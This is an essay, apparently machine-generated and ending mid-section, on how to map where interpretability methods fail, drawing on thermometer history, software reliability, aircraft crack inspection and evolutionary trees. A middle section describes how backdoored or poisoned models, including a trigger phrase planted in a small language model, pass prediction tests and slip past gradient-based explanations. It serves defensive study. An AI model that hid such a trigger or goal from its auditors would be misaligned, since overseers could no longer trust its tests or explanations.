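# Mapping the failure boundaries of interpretability methods

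## What does it mean for a measuring method to have a failure boundary?

Interpretability is the part of AI research that studies what happens inside neural networks. A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the parameters of that arithmetic, so a developer can inspect every number in a finished network without knowing what any of them is for. An interpretability method takes a network, and usually some inputs, and returns a claim about the computation inside, such as that one word in the prompt decided the answer or that a handful of components do the addition. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists what researchers hope to do with such claims, including watching AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning and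 predicting how they will act in new situations.

Those uses depend on the claims being right. An interpretability method is a kind of measuring instrument, and one way to learn how far to trust an instrument is to find the conditions in which it fails. The mercury thermometer is a good example because it is simple and because capable observers trusted it for nearly fifty years in conditions where it did not work.

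### Mercury in the cold

In the winter of 1734–35 the naturalist Johann Georg Gmelin, travelling through Siberia for the Russian Academy, recorded −120°F (about −84°C) at Yeniseisk. He trusted the figure because he believed that a thermometer, unlike the senses, could not be wrong. Readings like it persuaded most naturalists that Siberia was nearly 100 degrees colder than the northernmost parts of Europe. In *History of the Congelation of Quicksilver*, Charles Blagden (1783) reexamined the old records and explained the error. Mercury freezes at about −39°F and shrinks as it freezes. A thermometer shows temperature through the volume of its mercury, so once some of it froze, the column dropped mainly because of the freezing rather than further cold. The air at Yeniseisk was probably only a few degrees below −39°F.

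Gmelin had hints that his mercury was freezing. At Kirenga Fort in 1737 his thermometer stood at −46°F for two days, fell to −108°F by noon, and then climbed to −19°F within half an hour. According to Blagden's reconstruction, the mercury had frozen and stuck in the tube; when the weather warmed, the thin thread melted first and dropped, and then the mass in the bulb melted and pushed it back up. Gmelin also saw gaps in the column, which he took for air bubbles and tried to remove with a steel wire. At Yakutsk a colleague wrote to him that the mercury in his barometer had frozen. Gmelin decided that moisture left over from cleaning had frozen instead, because the same mercury, once dried, stayed liquid at what the mercury thermometer showed to be a lower temperature.

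In December 1759 Joseph Adam Braun, a professor in St Petersburg, cooled a thermometer in nitric acid and snow until it read −352°F, and found the mercury immovable. Eleven days after his first trial he broke a bulb and hammered the metal flat. Although he had seen solid mercury and knew that it contracts on freezing, he still attributed the column's entire fall to a drop in temperature, and early estimates of the freezing point ran to five or six hundred degrees below zero.

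Solving the problem required a temperature that someone could identify without relying on the mercury column. The chemists Joseph Black and Henry Cavendish each saw that freezing could provide one, because a liquid stays at a single temperature from when it begins to freeze until all of it is solid. Cavendish (1783), in *Observations on Mr. Hutchins's Experiments for Determining the Degree of Cold*, describes the apparatus he built on this principle. A small mercury thermometer had its bulb inside a glass cylinder of mercury, and both were to be lowered into a freezing mixture. While the mercury in the cylinder was part solid and part liquid, the bulb had to be at the freezing point. Thomas Hutchins, governor of Albany Fort on Hudson's Bay, ran the experiments and reported them in *Experiments for ascertaining the Point of Mercurial Congelation*.

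In the first trial, the inner thermometer fell to −40°F and stayed there for about half an hour. A second mercury thermometer, placed directly in the mixture, fell to −448°F. Alcohol thermometers, which do not freeze at these temperatures, measured the mixture at only about two and a half degrees below mercury's freezing point. Cavendish then had the surviving instruments checked in London against melting ice and boiling water, found that the scale read a little over a degree too low near −40°F, and arrived at a freezing point of −39°F to the nearest degree.

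The new method also had limits. In several later trials the inner thermometer fell past −40°F without pausing, and in one it stopped at −79°F while the mercury around it was still liquid. Cavendish attributed this to what is now called supercooling. Mercury can cool a few degrees below its freezing point before it starts to freeze, so the mercury inside the thermometer sometimes froze before the mercury around it. Matthew Guthrie, a physician in St Petersburg, saw the same effect when he tried Black's version of the experiment. His thermometer fell below −305°F in mercury that was still liquid, and he concluded that anyone who had seen mercury freeze in the open air must have had an impure sample.

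### Ground truth, and two ways to fail

Ground truth is the correct answer, known independently of the method under test. Gmelin had no ground truth at Yakutsk, because he used more mercury to check a claim about frozen mercury. Cavendish got it from the physics of freezing and used the alcohol thermometers as a second source.

It can be hard to tell how independent a check is. In *Inventing temperature*, the philosopher Hasok Chang asks how scientists assessed thermometers without relying on thermometers. Thermometers filled with different liquids can disagree. NYU's course notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, reproduce a comparison in which mercury, alcohol and water thermometers all read 0 and 100 at the two fixed points, but when mercury reads 25, alcohol reads 22 and water 5. Hutchins's result assumed that mercury contracts evenly down to its freezing point. In 1837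 the physicist Claude Pouillet tested the region near that point with an air thermometer, a thermocouple (which converts heat into electric current) and six alcohol thermometers. According to the NYU notes, the thermocouple gave −40.5°C for the freezing of mercury, and every alcohol thermometer came within half a degree of that. These readings were closer to one another than to the modern value of −38.8°C, though they were easily accurate enough to rule out −120°F.

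A reading can be wrong in two ways. A false positive reports something that is absent, as Gmelin's thermometer did when it indicated that Siberia was colder than −100°F. A false negative misses something that is present, as Gmelin did when he judged that the barometer had not frozen, although it had. A column stuck at −46°F would also have missed any change in the weather while it was stuck.

The more important difference, for a user, is whether the failure shows. A silent failure is a wrong reading that looks like a normal one. The figure of −120°F was a number on the scale like any other. A flagged failure is one that the method itself marks as wrong or unreliable. Gmelin's thermometer came close to this in the Urals in 1742, when the mercury sank into the bulb, below the last mark at −96°F, and left him with no number to write down. The gaps in the column came close too, since they appeared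 whenever it fell too far, but nobody had worked out what they meant, and a symptom nobody can read does not work as a flag. Andrew Hellant, an official in Lapland, had a better warning in 1760. He found a thermometer with its mercury in the bulb and assumed it had broken. Then he saw that the other thermometers beside it had done the same, and took their agreement as proof of the cold. They were all mercury thermometers. (Some modern instruments run a check on themselves and withhold a reading that fails it.)

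### Drawing the line

Let *w* stand for the conditions in which someone uses a method. For a thermometer, *w* includes the temperature, the purity of the mercury and how fast it cooled. Let *e*(*w*) be the error in those conditions, the size of the gap between the reading and the ground truth. Let *t* be the tolerance, the largest error the user can accept. The method is fit for use wherever *e*(*w*) ≤ *t*, and the failure boundary is the line in the space of possible conditions where *e*(*w*) passes *t*.

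By Cavendish's figures, one of the thermometers he sent to Hutchins, which Hutchins labelled A, read 29.9 in melting ice and 220.3 in boiling water, where it should have read 32 and 212. If its scale was even, its reading at a true temperature *T* was off by about 0.058*T* − 3.95 degrees. A user who can accept an error of 3 degrees may then rely on it down to about 16°F. With a tolerance of 5 degrees the limit moves to −18°F, and with 10 degrees it moves to about −39°F, where the mercury freezes. Even a tolerance of 50 degrees leaves the limit within a few degrees of that point, because the error jumps from about 6 degrees to as much as 400. One instrument can therefore have both an error that grows gradually and one that appears abruptly, and recalibration corrects only the gradual error.

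Supercooling blurs the failure boundary. In one of Hutchins's trials, the mercury in the thermometer cooled to −44½°F before it froze, so two thermometers at the same temperature could be on opposite sides of the boundary. We can either include more than the temperature in *w* to get a sharp boundary, or give the probability of failure at each point.

A method's failure boundary also depends on what the method is used for, so it makes little sense to state the boundary without stating the use. Blagden rejected Gmelin's readings for comparing climates, but he accepted them as good evidence that the air had been colder than −39°F, since otherwise the mercury would not have frozen. Cavendish put the failure to use by telling Hutchins to keep a spare mercury thermometer in the freezing mixture and watch it sink. As long as it kept sinking, the mixture was still cold enough to freeze mercury.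 The thermometer could not reliably measure the mixture's temperature, but it worked well for detecting whether the mixture was below that one threshold.

Users often judge a method by its average accuracy, its repeatability or its error bar instead. Hutchins's second trial shows how all three can look good while the reading is badly wrong. The inner thermometer stood at −95°F for an hour and a quarter. Anyone who looked at it during that time would have seen the same figure, so the reading was perfectly repeatable, and an error bar computed from repeated readings would have had a width of zero. But alcohol thermometers showed that Hutchins's mixtures never went much below −46°F, so every reading would have been nearly 50 degrees too low, and repeating them could not have revealed the error. Average accuracy can hide such a failure too, because the instrument was accurate to within a degree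 or two in ordinary weather. If a thermometer makes an error of that size for an hour and a quarter in a hundred-day winter, its average error over the season grows by less than three hundredths of a degree.

### What interpretability methods take in and give out

For an interpretability method, the conditions *w* include the network, the inputs, the method's settings and the strength of whatever the method is meant to detect. The error is harder to define than a thermometer's, because the answer may be a picture, a diagram or a label, and someone has to decide how to score it against the truth. The tolerance again depends on the use. A researcher hunting for ideas to test can accept many false positives, whereas an auditor who must certify that a network has no hidden goal cannot accept a single false negative. Most of the methods below work on activations, the intermediate numbers a network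 computes between input and output.

A saliency map scores each pixel or word of one input by how strongly the network's output would respond to a small change there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that such a map does not show how the network represents those pixels or words, or what it does with them. A map would be wrong if, for example, it highlighted a dog's face when the network had relied on the grass behind it.

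A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations, with labelled examples, to predict a property such as the gender of a noun. It measures how well the property can be read from those activations. As Sharkey and colleagues stress, this establishes a correlation, so the most common mistake is to conclude that the network uses a property that is merely present. The opposite mistake is to conclude that a property is absent when the network stores it in a form too complicated for the probe to detect.

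Activation patching runs a network on two different inputs, copies an activation from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. A large change suggests that the activation carries information the network needs. The method can wrongly suggest that a component is unimportant if other components compensate for the change, or that it is important if the copied activation pushes the network into a state it never reaches in normal use.

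Circuit discovery often applies such interventions on a large scale. It takes a network and a task and returns a circuit, which is a subset of the components, with the connections between them, that supposedly carries out the task. The circuit is wrong if it omits a component that contributes to the task or includes one that doesn't. Barez and colleagues add that most current methods trace only how the network produces a single token (a word or piece of a word), so even a correct circuit may explain little about behaviour that unfolds over a paragraph.

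A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes the activations at one point in a network and rewrites each as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. Researchers then name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. A reading is wrong if the feature is an artifact of the SAE's training and plays no part in the network's computation, or if the feature is real but has the wrong name. Barez and colleagues warn that many extracted features may be artifacts.

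A transcoder has a similar sparse design, but it learns to reproduce the output of one of the network's layers from that layer's input, so that researchers can study the transcoder's few active features in place of the layer. It misleads them if it computes the right output in a different way than the layer does.

All six can fail without any visible sign. A misleading saliency map is still a tidy picture, and a spurious feature still comes with a list of inputs that activate it. Researchers can't tell a good reading from a bad one by its format, so they use outside checks such as the null test, in which they run the whole method on a system known to lack what the method is meant to detect.

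### What makes a thermometer useful

AI safety researchers have also written about the comparison with thermometers. In *What Makes A Good Measurement Device?*, John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), uses it to criticize a proposal for automating interpretability. The proposal is to collect the explanations that researchers write for parts of a network, then train a second network to produce similar explanations. Wentworth compares this to building a thermometer by having people stick their fingers into things and report how hot the things feel, then training a network to imitate the reports.

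In Wentworth's account, a real thermometer has two advantages over the imitation. Its output is a single number, and everybody knows how to work with numbers. That number also predicts something else. If X reads hotter than Y and the two touch, X cools and Y warms, nearly every time and in a wide range of settings. Most of the scientific work was in noticing this pattern. He would like a similar interpretability tool that researchers can point at part of a network to get a simple output that reliably predicts other facts.

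Several commenters on the post doubted that the analogy carries over. One objected that temperature and weight are measurable because physicists understand the laws that govern them, whereas there is no comparable theory of what "alignment" would measure. Someone replied that the quantity need not be alignment, and that researchers have to discover, rather than choose, which quantities are natural to measure. The objector agreed but added that when a goal is not natural to measure, measures of it are in general much more likely to go wrong once somebody optimises for them, so they need more careful design. Another commenter argued that Wentworth had the direction of interpretation backwards. In this commenter's view, interpreting an object means mapping a theory onto it, more than one theory may fit, and a person has to choose among them.

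The exchange most relevant to failure boundaries was about human reports. A commenter interested in psychological measurement defended them, arguing that asking people is the most valid way to measure how hot something feels. The reply was that it is very unclear what such reports measure, and therefore unclear how a system trained on them would behave in new conditions, for instance which kinds of deception it would handle well. This seems right, and the thermometer example supports it. Blagden knew that Gmelin's readings had been good because liquid mercury contracts steadily as it cools, so he could say where they stopped being good. Someone who had only learned to imitate Gmelin's logbook would not have known to stop at −39°F.

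Wentworth's criteria do not locate the boundary by themselves. A frozen thermometer still gives a simple number, but that number can no longer be used to make predictions, and a user finds that out only by testing a prediction in the conditions that matter. Hellant did so by accident in January 1760, when he moved a thermometer reading −61°F out of the shade to see whether the low sun would affect it. Within an hour the mercury had dropped below −238°F. A thermometer that falls when warmed has stopped measuring temperature, but Hellant recorded the result as a curiosity and kept his readings.

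## Why is a record of success in typical cases not enough?

Gmelin had some reason to trust his thermometer. In ordinary weather it was accurate to within a degree or two, and if he had checked it a thousand times in a St Petersburg summer he would have found nothing wrong. He would also have learned nothing about how it behaved at −50°F. Researchers who defend an interpretability method by showing where it worked are in much the same position. The argument that they need other evidence has three premises:

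- Successes come from particular conditions, and they support the method only in conditions like those.
- The uses that matter most may fall outside those conditions.
- A success counts for little if the method would have given the same reading anyway.

If all of this is true, a longer list of successes doesn't help much, and somebody has to look for failures. Even when a method is used under exactly the conditions it was tested in, a record with no failures proves less than people tend to assume.

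### What 300 successes establish

Suppose a researcher tries a method on *n* independent cases with known answers, and it is right every time. If *p* is the chance that it fails on a case drawn from the same source, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a failure rate counts as compatible with the record when that chance is at least 5%, the highest compatible rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). This is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

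A method that succeeds 300 times in a row could still have a failure rate of 1%, since a method with that rate has a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of making no errors in 300 cases. By the same standard, the failure rate after ten straight successes could be as high as 26%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, a researcher needs about 3,000 successes and no failures.

A method with a failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of showing no failures. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that this method's failure rate is below the limit, because that probability also depends on how good such methods usually are.

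The rule assumes independent cases, and researchers can easily build test sets that break this assumption. If someone makes 300 prompts by putting different names into ten templates, and the method either works on a whole template or fails on all of it, the effective sample size is ten and the limit goes back up to 26%. The sample size also depends on what counts as a case. If the claim is that a method finds hidden goals in networks, each case is a whole network with a known hidden goal, so running the method on thousands of prompts in one such network gives a sample of one.

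The limit also applies only to the kind of case the researcher sampled. Suppose the 300 cases are typical of 90% of the cases the method will be used on, and nobody has tested the other 10%. The failure rate could be as high as 1% in the tested group and 100% in the untested group, so the overall limit is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%, or about 11%. With 30,000 successes instead of 300, it would still be about 10%. After a fairly small number of tests, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the untested group, and more tests on familiar cases can't remove it.

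### Testing for very low failure rates

Engineers who build flight-control software know this arithmetic well because they need such low failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. A system at that limit runs for about 10 billion hours, on average, before it fails, so a tester with one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the expected wait is still 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate of the failure rate.

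Such requirements are more reasonable than they look. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, even at a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement would also require too much testing. Butler and Finelli try this with data from an experiment in which a program's failure rate fell from 0.98 per input to less than 0.001 as programmers removed its first six bugs. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

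Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the system's estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. They explain that testing tends to find the frequent faults first, so each remaining fault is harder to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. They cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

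A known failure rate of 1% would be fine for most interpretability methods, which don't need to be as reliable as an aircraft. But some of the difficulties are the same at any level of reliability. Butler and Finelli point out that a tester must also decide whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it. In interpretability this can be most of the work, since researchers usually don't know what a network computes and may have to build a special network to find out.

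Littlewood and Strigini add that a program's reliability depends on the environment it runs in. The same operating system can be dependable at one site and troublesome at another, and they knew of no way to predict reliability in one environment from tests in another. Researchers have the same problem when they validate an interpretability method on a small network or short prompts and then apply it to a large network or a long conversation.

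They also argue that software fails on specific and non-obvious combinations of events, and that engineers cannot assume similar inputs will give similar results. A mercury thermometer, by contrast, fails under one identifiable stress, extreme cold. If interpretability methods fail the way software does, their failures may have no smooth boundary, and a map of them could have gaps as serious as those in a list of successes. Probably only some of these failures depend on a measurable quantity, such as the strength of a signal, and experiments are needed to show which.

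### Successes that would have happened anyway

Some successes are much stronger evidence than others, though the argument so far has counted them equally. Hutchins's first trial alone was strong evidence that the mercury reading of −448°F was false, because in a mixture that cold the alcohol thermometers would have read much lower than they did.

The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo argues that data support a claim only if, besides fitting it, they come from a severe test, meaning one that would very probably have exposed the claim as false if it were false. The readings from Hellant's thermometers in Lapland fitted his belief in an extraordinary cold, but the thermometers would have agreed with one another just as well if their mercury had frozen, so their agreement didn't test that belief.

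Suppose a researcher tests the claim that a network recognises dogs by their faces. She computes saliency maps for twenty photographs of dogs, and all twenty highlight the face, which fits the claim. But the maps might have looked the same even if the network relied on the grass behind the dog. This could happen if the method tends to highlight sharp edges and strong contrasts whatever the network does, because a dog's face has plenty of both and a blurred lawn has few. Twenty photographs would then be no better evidence than one, since the same bias would produce the result in each.

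To make the test severe, the researcher needs a situation where the claim and its rival would lead to different results. She could paste the same dogs onto sand and see whether the network still recognises them, or blur the faces and leave the grass alone. She could also test the method itself by training a second network on pictures in which only the grass predicts the label, then checking whether the highlighting moves to the grass. If it stays on the face, the original twenty maps are worthless as evidence for the claim, but if it moves, they provide some evidence even without any new dog photographs.

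A test is severe only relative to the errors that somebody thought of. The grass experiment gives little evidence about whether the network uses the collar, because the collar sits next to the face and would often fall inside the same highlighted patch. Mayo's requirement therefore doesn't certify that a method is sound, but researchers can use it to ask of every reported success how the result would have looked if the claim were wrong.

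### Two models that no ordinary test can tell apart

In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) prove a more formal version of the argument for tests of a model's predictions. Their "separation theorem" states that two models can agree exactly on every measure that a tester can compute from the inputs, outputs and correct labels on the test distribution (the range of cases from which the tester draws), while one of them relies on something quite different and does much worse after deployment. These measures include accuracy and calibration, which compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right.

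The proof constructs the two models. Let the first compute a score *s*(*x*) for each input *x* and answer "yes" when the score is above zero. Add an input feature *v* that is zero in every case the tester could draw. The first model ignores *v*, and the second computes

*s*′(*x*) = *s*(*x*) + *W* · *v*(*x*),

where *W* is some large number. On the test distribution *v* is always zero, so the two scores are identical and so is every measure based on them. If *v* becomes 1 in some cases after deployment, the second model's score jumps by *W* in those cases and many of its answers flip. A monitor that sees only test predictions can do no better than guess which model it has, because it gets the same data from both.

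Shakhovska and colleagues checked this on a small artificial problem with twelve features. They added a column of zeros and gave it a weight of 8 in the second model. The two models made identical predictions on the test data, but when the column was no longer all zeros, the first had an accuracy of 0.82 and the second 0.41. If the extra feature varies a little during testing, the test measures also differ a little, but a tester would need to look very closely to notice.

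Shakhovska and colleagues acknowledge that their construction is contrived. They call it an existence witness and do not claim that deployed models typically contain such a feature. The mathematics is also elementary, because it only requires that two functions can agree on one set of inputs and differ on another. The theorem rules out a certain kind of guarantee but does not show how often models go wrong in this way. Its closest realistic counterpart is a backdoor, where an attacker trains a model to misbehave whenever a rare trigger appears.

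An interpretability method may also miss the difference. In the proof, the planted weight shows up in a sensitivity map, which records how strongly the score responds to a small change in each feature. It shows up on the test data because the model is linear, so its sensitivity to *v* is the same everywhere. Suppose we replace the added term with 2*W* · max(0, *v* − ½), which a standard component of neural networks can compute. The term is still zero on every test case and still equals *W* when *v* is 1. But now a small change around *v* = 0 has no effect, so the two models' sensitivity maps also match on the test data. A gradient-based method run on ordinary inputs would therefore miss the planted term, though someone who read the weights directly might still find it.

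Their experiments support this. In one, they planted a rare cue in the training data of a classifier that predicts which Telegram messages people will forward widely. With the heaviest poisoning, the classifier misclassified 88% of the attacker's messages as widely forwarded, up from 28%, while its validation accuracy rose from 0.73 to 0.89. Their measure of how far the model's explanation had drifted also rose, from 0.10 to 0.18, and tracked the attack's success fairly closely. However, they had set the acceptable limit at 0.20, so the poisoned model would have passed that check too.

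In a second experiment they planted a trigger phrase in a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The attack worked 99% of the time once a fifth of one class's training examples contained the phrase, and the checks on clean data barely moved. The explanations, which they also computed on clean inputs, did not reveal the trigger either. They ran each level of poisoning only once, so the exact figures are rough, but the reason for the miss is clear, since the phrase never appeared in the inputs they explained. (They also built a run-time monitor meant to notice when a system has left the conditions it was tested in.)

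The same reasoning applies to interpretability methods themselves. Two methods can agree on every validation case and disagree on the first case of a new kind. Scoring the validation cases more carefully will not show which method to trust on the new case.

### How successes reach the page

The arithmetic above assumed that researchers report every trial. In practice they choose which examples to print, which weakens the evidence further. In genomics, for example, a network learns to predict whether a protein will bind to a stretch of DNA, and an interpretability method scores each letter by its importance. Biologists already know some of the binding sites, so researchers can check the scores against them. The researchers then print a few stretches in which the highest scores fall on a known site.

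If the method finds the site only 20% of the time and the researcher runs it on 50 stretches, the chance of at least five good pictures is about 98%. A reader who sees those five can't tell this method from one that is nearly always right. To tell them apart, the reader needs the scores for all 50, or at least an honest account of how the researcher picked the five.

Even the full set of scores would leave a problem, because a known binding site is ground truth about biology, not about the network. The network might have learned that the protein tends to bind stretches with a high proportion of the letters G and C, without using the site itself. A map that highlighted the site would then agree with the known biology but be wrong about how the network makes its predictions.

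Selecting favourable examples also affects which methods researchers develop. If a method earns its reputation through its best pictures, its developers have a reason to improve the best case but little reason to work on the average or worst case, which is what an auditor cares about. Judging explanations by whether they seem sensible has a similar effect, because it favours methods that do well on mechanisms simple enough for a person to recognise.

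Some evidence suggests that the field puts little effort into checking where its methods fail. A post by surajsrinivas, *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, describes a survey of explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences, conducted with the help of a language model. Most of the accepted papers proposed new methods, and very few dealt with applications, evaluation or definitions. This suggests that readers of a typical paper should not expect to learn where its method stops working, though it doesn't show that the methods are bad.

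### The case for judging methods by their use

Some leading interpretability researchers would prioritize other work over mapping where methods fail. In 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues argued for a pragmatic approach in which researchers judge a method by whether it helps with a concrete task. This approach has many merits.

A concrete task can severely test an explanation. Suppose an explanation leads an engineer to predict that removing one component will stop a certain error. If the error stops and everything else keeps working, the explanation has passed a test it could easily have failed, which is much better evidence than plausibility alone. A task also allows a comparison with simpler tools. If a method does no better than reading the model's output, studying its failure boundary won't fix that problem.

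Mapping a method's failures also takes time and effort that may yield little. The range of possible conditions has no obvious end, and if Littlewood and Strigini's description of software failures applies here, much of it may contain isolated failures that no systematic search would find. Methods also go out of date, so a group that spends a year mapping a technique's limits may finish after everyone has moved on to a different one. And researchers can usually map those limits only on small or artificial networks where they know the answer, so a failure they find there may never occur in the networks people use. This last objection applies to the separation theorem and its column of zeros.

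Exploratory work requires even less knowledge of where a method fails, because a researcher who uses the method to get ideas will test each one before believing it. If one lead in ten is right and a follow-up experiment takes a day, a discovery takes ten days on average, and whether that is acceptable depends on the value of the discovery. She doesn't need to know in advance which leads are wrong. Requiring a full failure map at this stage would mostly stop people from trying new things.

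The pragmatic view runs into trouble when nobody can check the result. Success on a sample of tasks is still subject to the same 3/*n* limit, and it still doesn't show how the method performs under conditions outside the sample. This matters little if the method will go on doing the same task, because someone will notice when it stops helping. But many people want to use interpretability where the outcome comes too late or never comes at all, such as when deciding whether a model that behaves well in every test has a hidden goal. Researchers then have to use stand-in tasks with known answers, and they need some reason to think the stand-ins resemble the real case in the ways that affect the method. Finding out which differences affect the method means looking for its failure boundary.

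Whether a good record is enough depends mostly on what happens after the reading. Nanda and colleagues are right that a good record on the task is enough when someone tests the reading independently before acting on it, as in exploration, debugging and much ordinary engineering. But when the reading is the last step before a decision, as when an auditor certifies that a model is free of some defect, the auditor also needs to know what the method misses and under what conditions.

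In some uses, people notice one kind of error but not another. Suppose a probe uses a model's activations to flag suspicious conversations for human review. The reviewers check every false alarm, so they soon learn the false alarm rate, and nobody needs to study it in advance. Nobody reads the conversations that the probe doesn't flag, so it could keep missing bad ones for years without losing its good reputation. The operators can partly fix this by having reviewers also read a random sample of the unflagged conversations. If the reviewers read 3,000, judge every one correctly and find none bad, then the operators can be 95% confident that at most about one in a thousand unflagged conversations is bad. That estimate holds only while the conversations, and the people trying to get around the probe, stay the same.

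## How do other fields find the limits of their instruments?

Much like the operators of that probe, an aircraft inspector soon hears about her false alarms but may not hear about a crack she missed until the part breaks. Her employer can't wait for that, so engineers plant cracks and count how many she finds. Researchers in evolutionary biology, clinical testing and brain imaging have found other ways to learn where a method stops working. In one medical case, people had early reports of a failure but didn't measure it properly for decades.

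### Cracks in aircraft parts

Inspectors look for cracks in engine disks and airframes by sending ultrasound through the metal, by inducing electric currents that a crack disturbs, or by applying a fluorescent dye that seeps into any opening. They find large cracks more easily than small ones, but no single size separates the cracks they always find from those they always miss. Engineers therefore plot a detection curve, written POD(*a*), which gives the probability of detection for a crack of size *a*.

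The US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009) is a handbook for measuring this curve. It defines the aim of a trial as finding the largest crack the system can miss, rather than the smallest it can find. A skilled inspector on a good day might find a crack 0.1 mm long, while a colleague with the same equipment misses a 2 mm crack, which is the one airlines need to know about.

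In a trial, inspectors examine test pieces that have cracks of known size in some places and none in others. The handbook recommends at least 60 cracked sites if the inspector reports only a hit or a miss, or at least 40 if the instrument also gives a signal strength. It recommends at least three times as many uncracked sites, to discourage guessing and to let the engineers estimate the rate of false alarms. Most of the cracks should be of intermediate size, because a crack that everyone finds or nobody finds reveals little about the curve. The engineers should pick inspectors at random from those who will do the job, since a trial with only the best inspector is invalid, and they should prevent inspectors from becoming familiar with the test pieces.

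When the instrument gives a signal strength, the curve follows from how the signal grows with crack size. Suppose that the logarithm of the signal rises in a straight line with the logarithm of *a*, with some normally distributed scatter, and that the inspector reports a crack whenever the signal passes a threshold. Then

POD(*a*) = Φ((ln *a* − ln *a*₅₀) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, *a*₅₀ is the size that inspectors find half the time, and σ describes how gradually the curve climbs. If *a*₅₀ is 0.5 mm and σ is 0.4, inspectors find 90% of cracks that are about 0.83 mm long. A lower threshold would shift the whole curve towards smaller cracks, but it would also produce more false alarms, so engineers have to report both.

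The figure of 0.83 mm is an estimate, and about half of such estimates are too small. Engineers therefore use a larger value, *a*₉₀/₉₅, calculated to exceed the true 90% size in 95% of similar trials. They can then assume that a part that has just passed inspection contains a crack of that size, work out how long the crack would take to become dangerous, and schedule the next inspection before then.

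NASA often uses a shorter trial. According to an engineering handbook on the website of AFGROW, a program for predicting crack growth, the Air Force prefers to estimate the whole curve, whereas NASA qualifies its vendors on cracks of a single size. ASTM's *Quantifying Probability of Detection (POD) Using the Binomial Distribution* explains the usual rule that an inspector must find 29 cracks out of 29 to pass. Someone who finds only 90% of such cracks has a 0.9²⁹ chance of a perfect score, or about 4.7%. A perfect score therefore supports a detection rate of at least 90%, with 95% confidence. With 28 cracks the chance would be 5.2%, just above the 5% limit. This is the same arithmetic as the 3/*n* rule, for a user who can accept missing one crack in ten.

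Good inspectors often fail under this rule. An inspector who finds 95% of cracks has only a 23% chance of finding all 29, and one who finds 99% still fails about one time in four. A trial that allows one miss needs 46 cracks to support the same claim. The rule also covers only one crack size, so engineers need separate evidence that larger cracks are easier to find. It doesn't measure false alarms either, since an inspector who reported a crack everywhere would score 29 out of 29.

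Averages can mislead here, as they did with Hutchins's thermometers. In one of the Department of Defense handbook's worked examples, an analyst pools data from four engine disks and gets a single curve, with an *a*₉₀/₉₅ of 132 thousandths of an inch (about 3.4 mm), that describes none of them. The handbook also calls it a common misconception that repeated inspections improve detection. If the first inspection misses a crack because of the crack's orientation, the second will probably miss it too.

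Even in this field, an important set of limits went unexamined for about fifty years. NASA's standard for spacecraft parts gives, for each inspection method, a crack size that most certified inspectors should be able to find with 90% probability. NASA recently traced these sizes to their origins in the 1970s and found that they were smaller than a modern analysis would allow, because of how engineers had made the test cracks and analysed the results. According to NASA's account of the work, nobody had rigorously investigated the question until a team checking a new statistical method noticed inconsistencies. Many programmes since the Space Shuttle had used the old sizes successfully without exposing the error.

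### When more data make the answer worse

Biologists reconstruct evolutionary trees from the characters of living species, such as the shape of a bone or the letter at one position in a gene. The parsimony method picks the tree that needs the fewest evolutionary changes to explain those characters. Felsenstein (1978), in *Cases in which Parsimony or Compatibility Methods Will be Positively Misleading*, proved that parsimony sometimes picks the wrong tree, and that in these cases collecting more data makes it more likely to pick that tree.

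One of his cases has four species and characters with two states, 0 and 1. In the true tree, a short middle segment separates A and B from C and D. A character has a fairly high probability *P* of changing along each of the long branches to A and C, and a lower probability *Q* of changing along each of the short branches to B and D or along the middle segment. Only characters that split the species two against two affect which tree parsimony chooses. If a character changes once on the middle segment, A and B share one state and C and D share the other, which supports the true tree. But if it changes separately on both long branches, A and C match by coincidence, and parsimony counts the match as evidence that they are related.

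Felsenstein showed that parsimony converges on the true tree only if

*P*² < *Q*(1 − *Q*).

When *Q* is small, this means roughly that two coincidental changes on the long branches must be less likely than a single change on the middle segment.

If *Q* is 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.0475, so the boundary is at *P* ≈ 0.22. If *P* is 0.3, about 41 of every 1,000 characters support the true tree, 79 support the tree that pairs A with C, and 23 support the third tree. A biologist would have roughly a one in ten chance of getting the right tree with 100 characters, and about a one in 5,000 chance with 1,000. If *P* is 0.2 instead, about 43 characters in 1,000 support the true tree and 37 support the tree that pairs A with C, so more data help, though slowly. The result settles faster when *P* is 0.3 than when it is 0.2, so a biologist who trusted results that stayed the same as data accumulated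 would be more confident in the wrong tree than in the right one.

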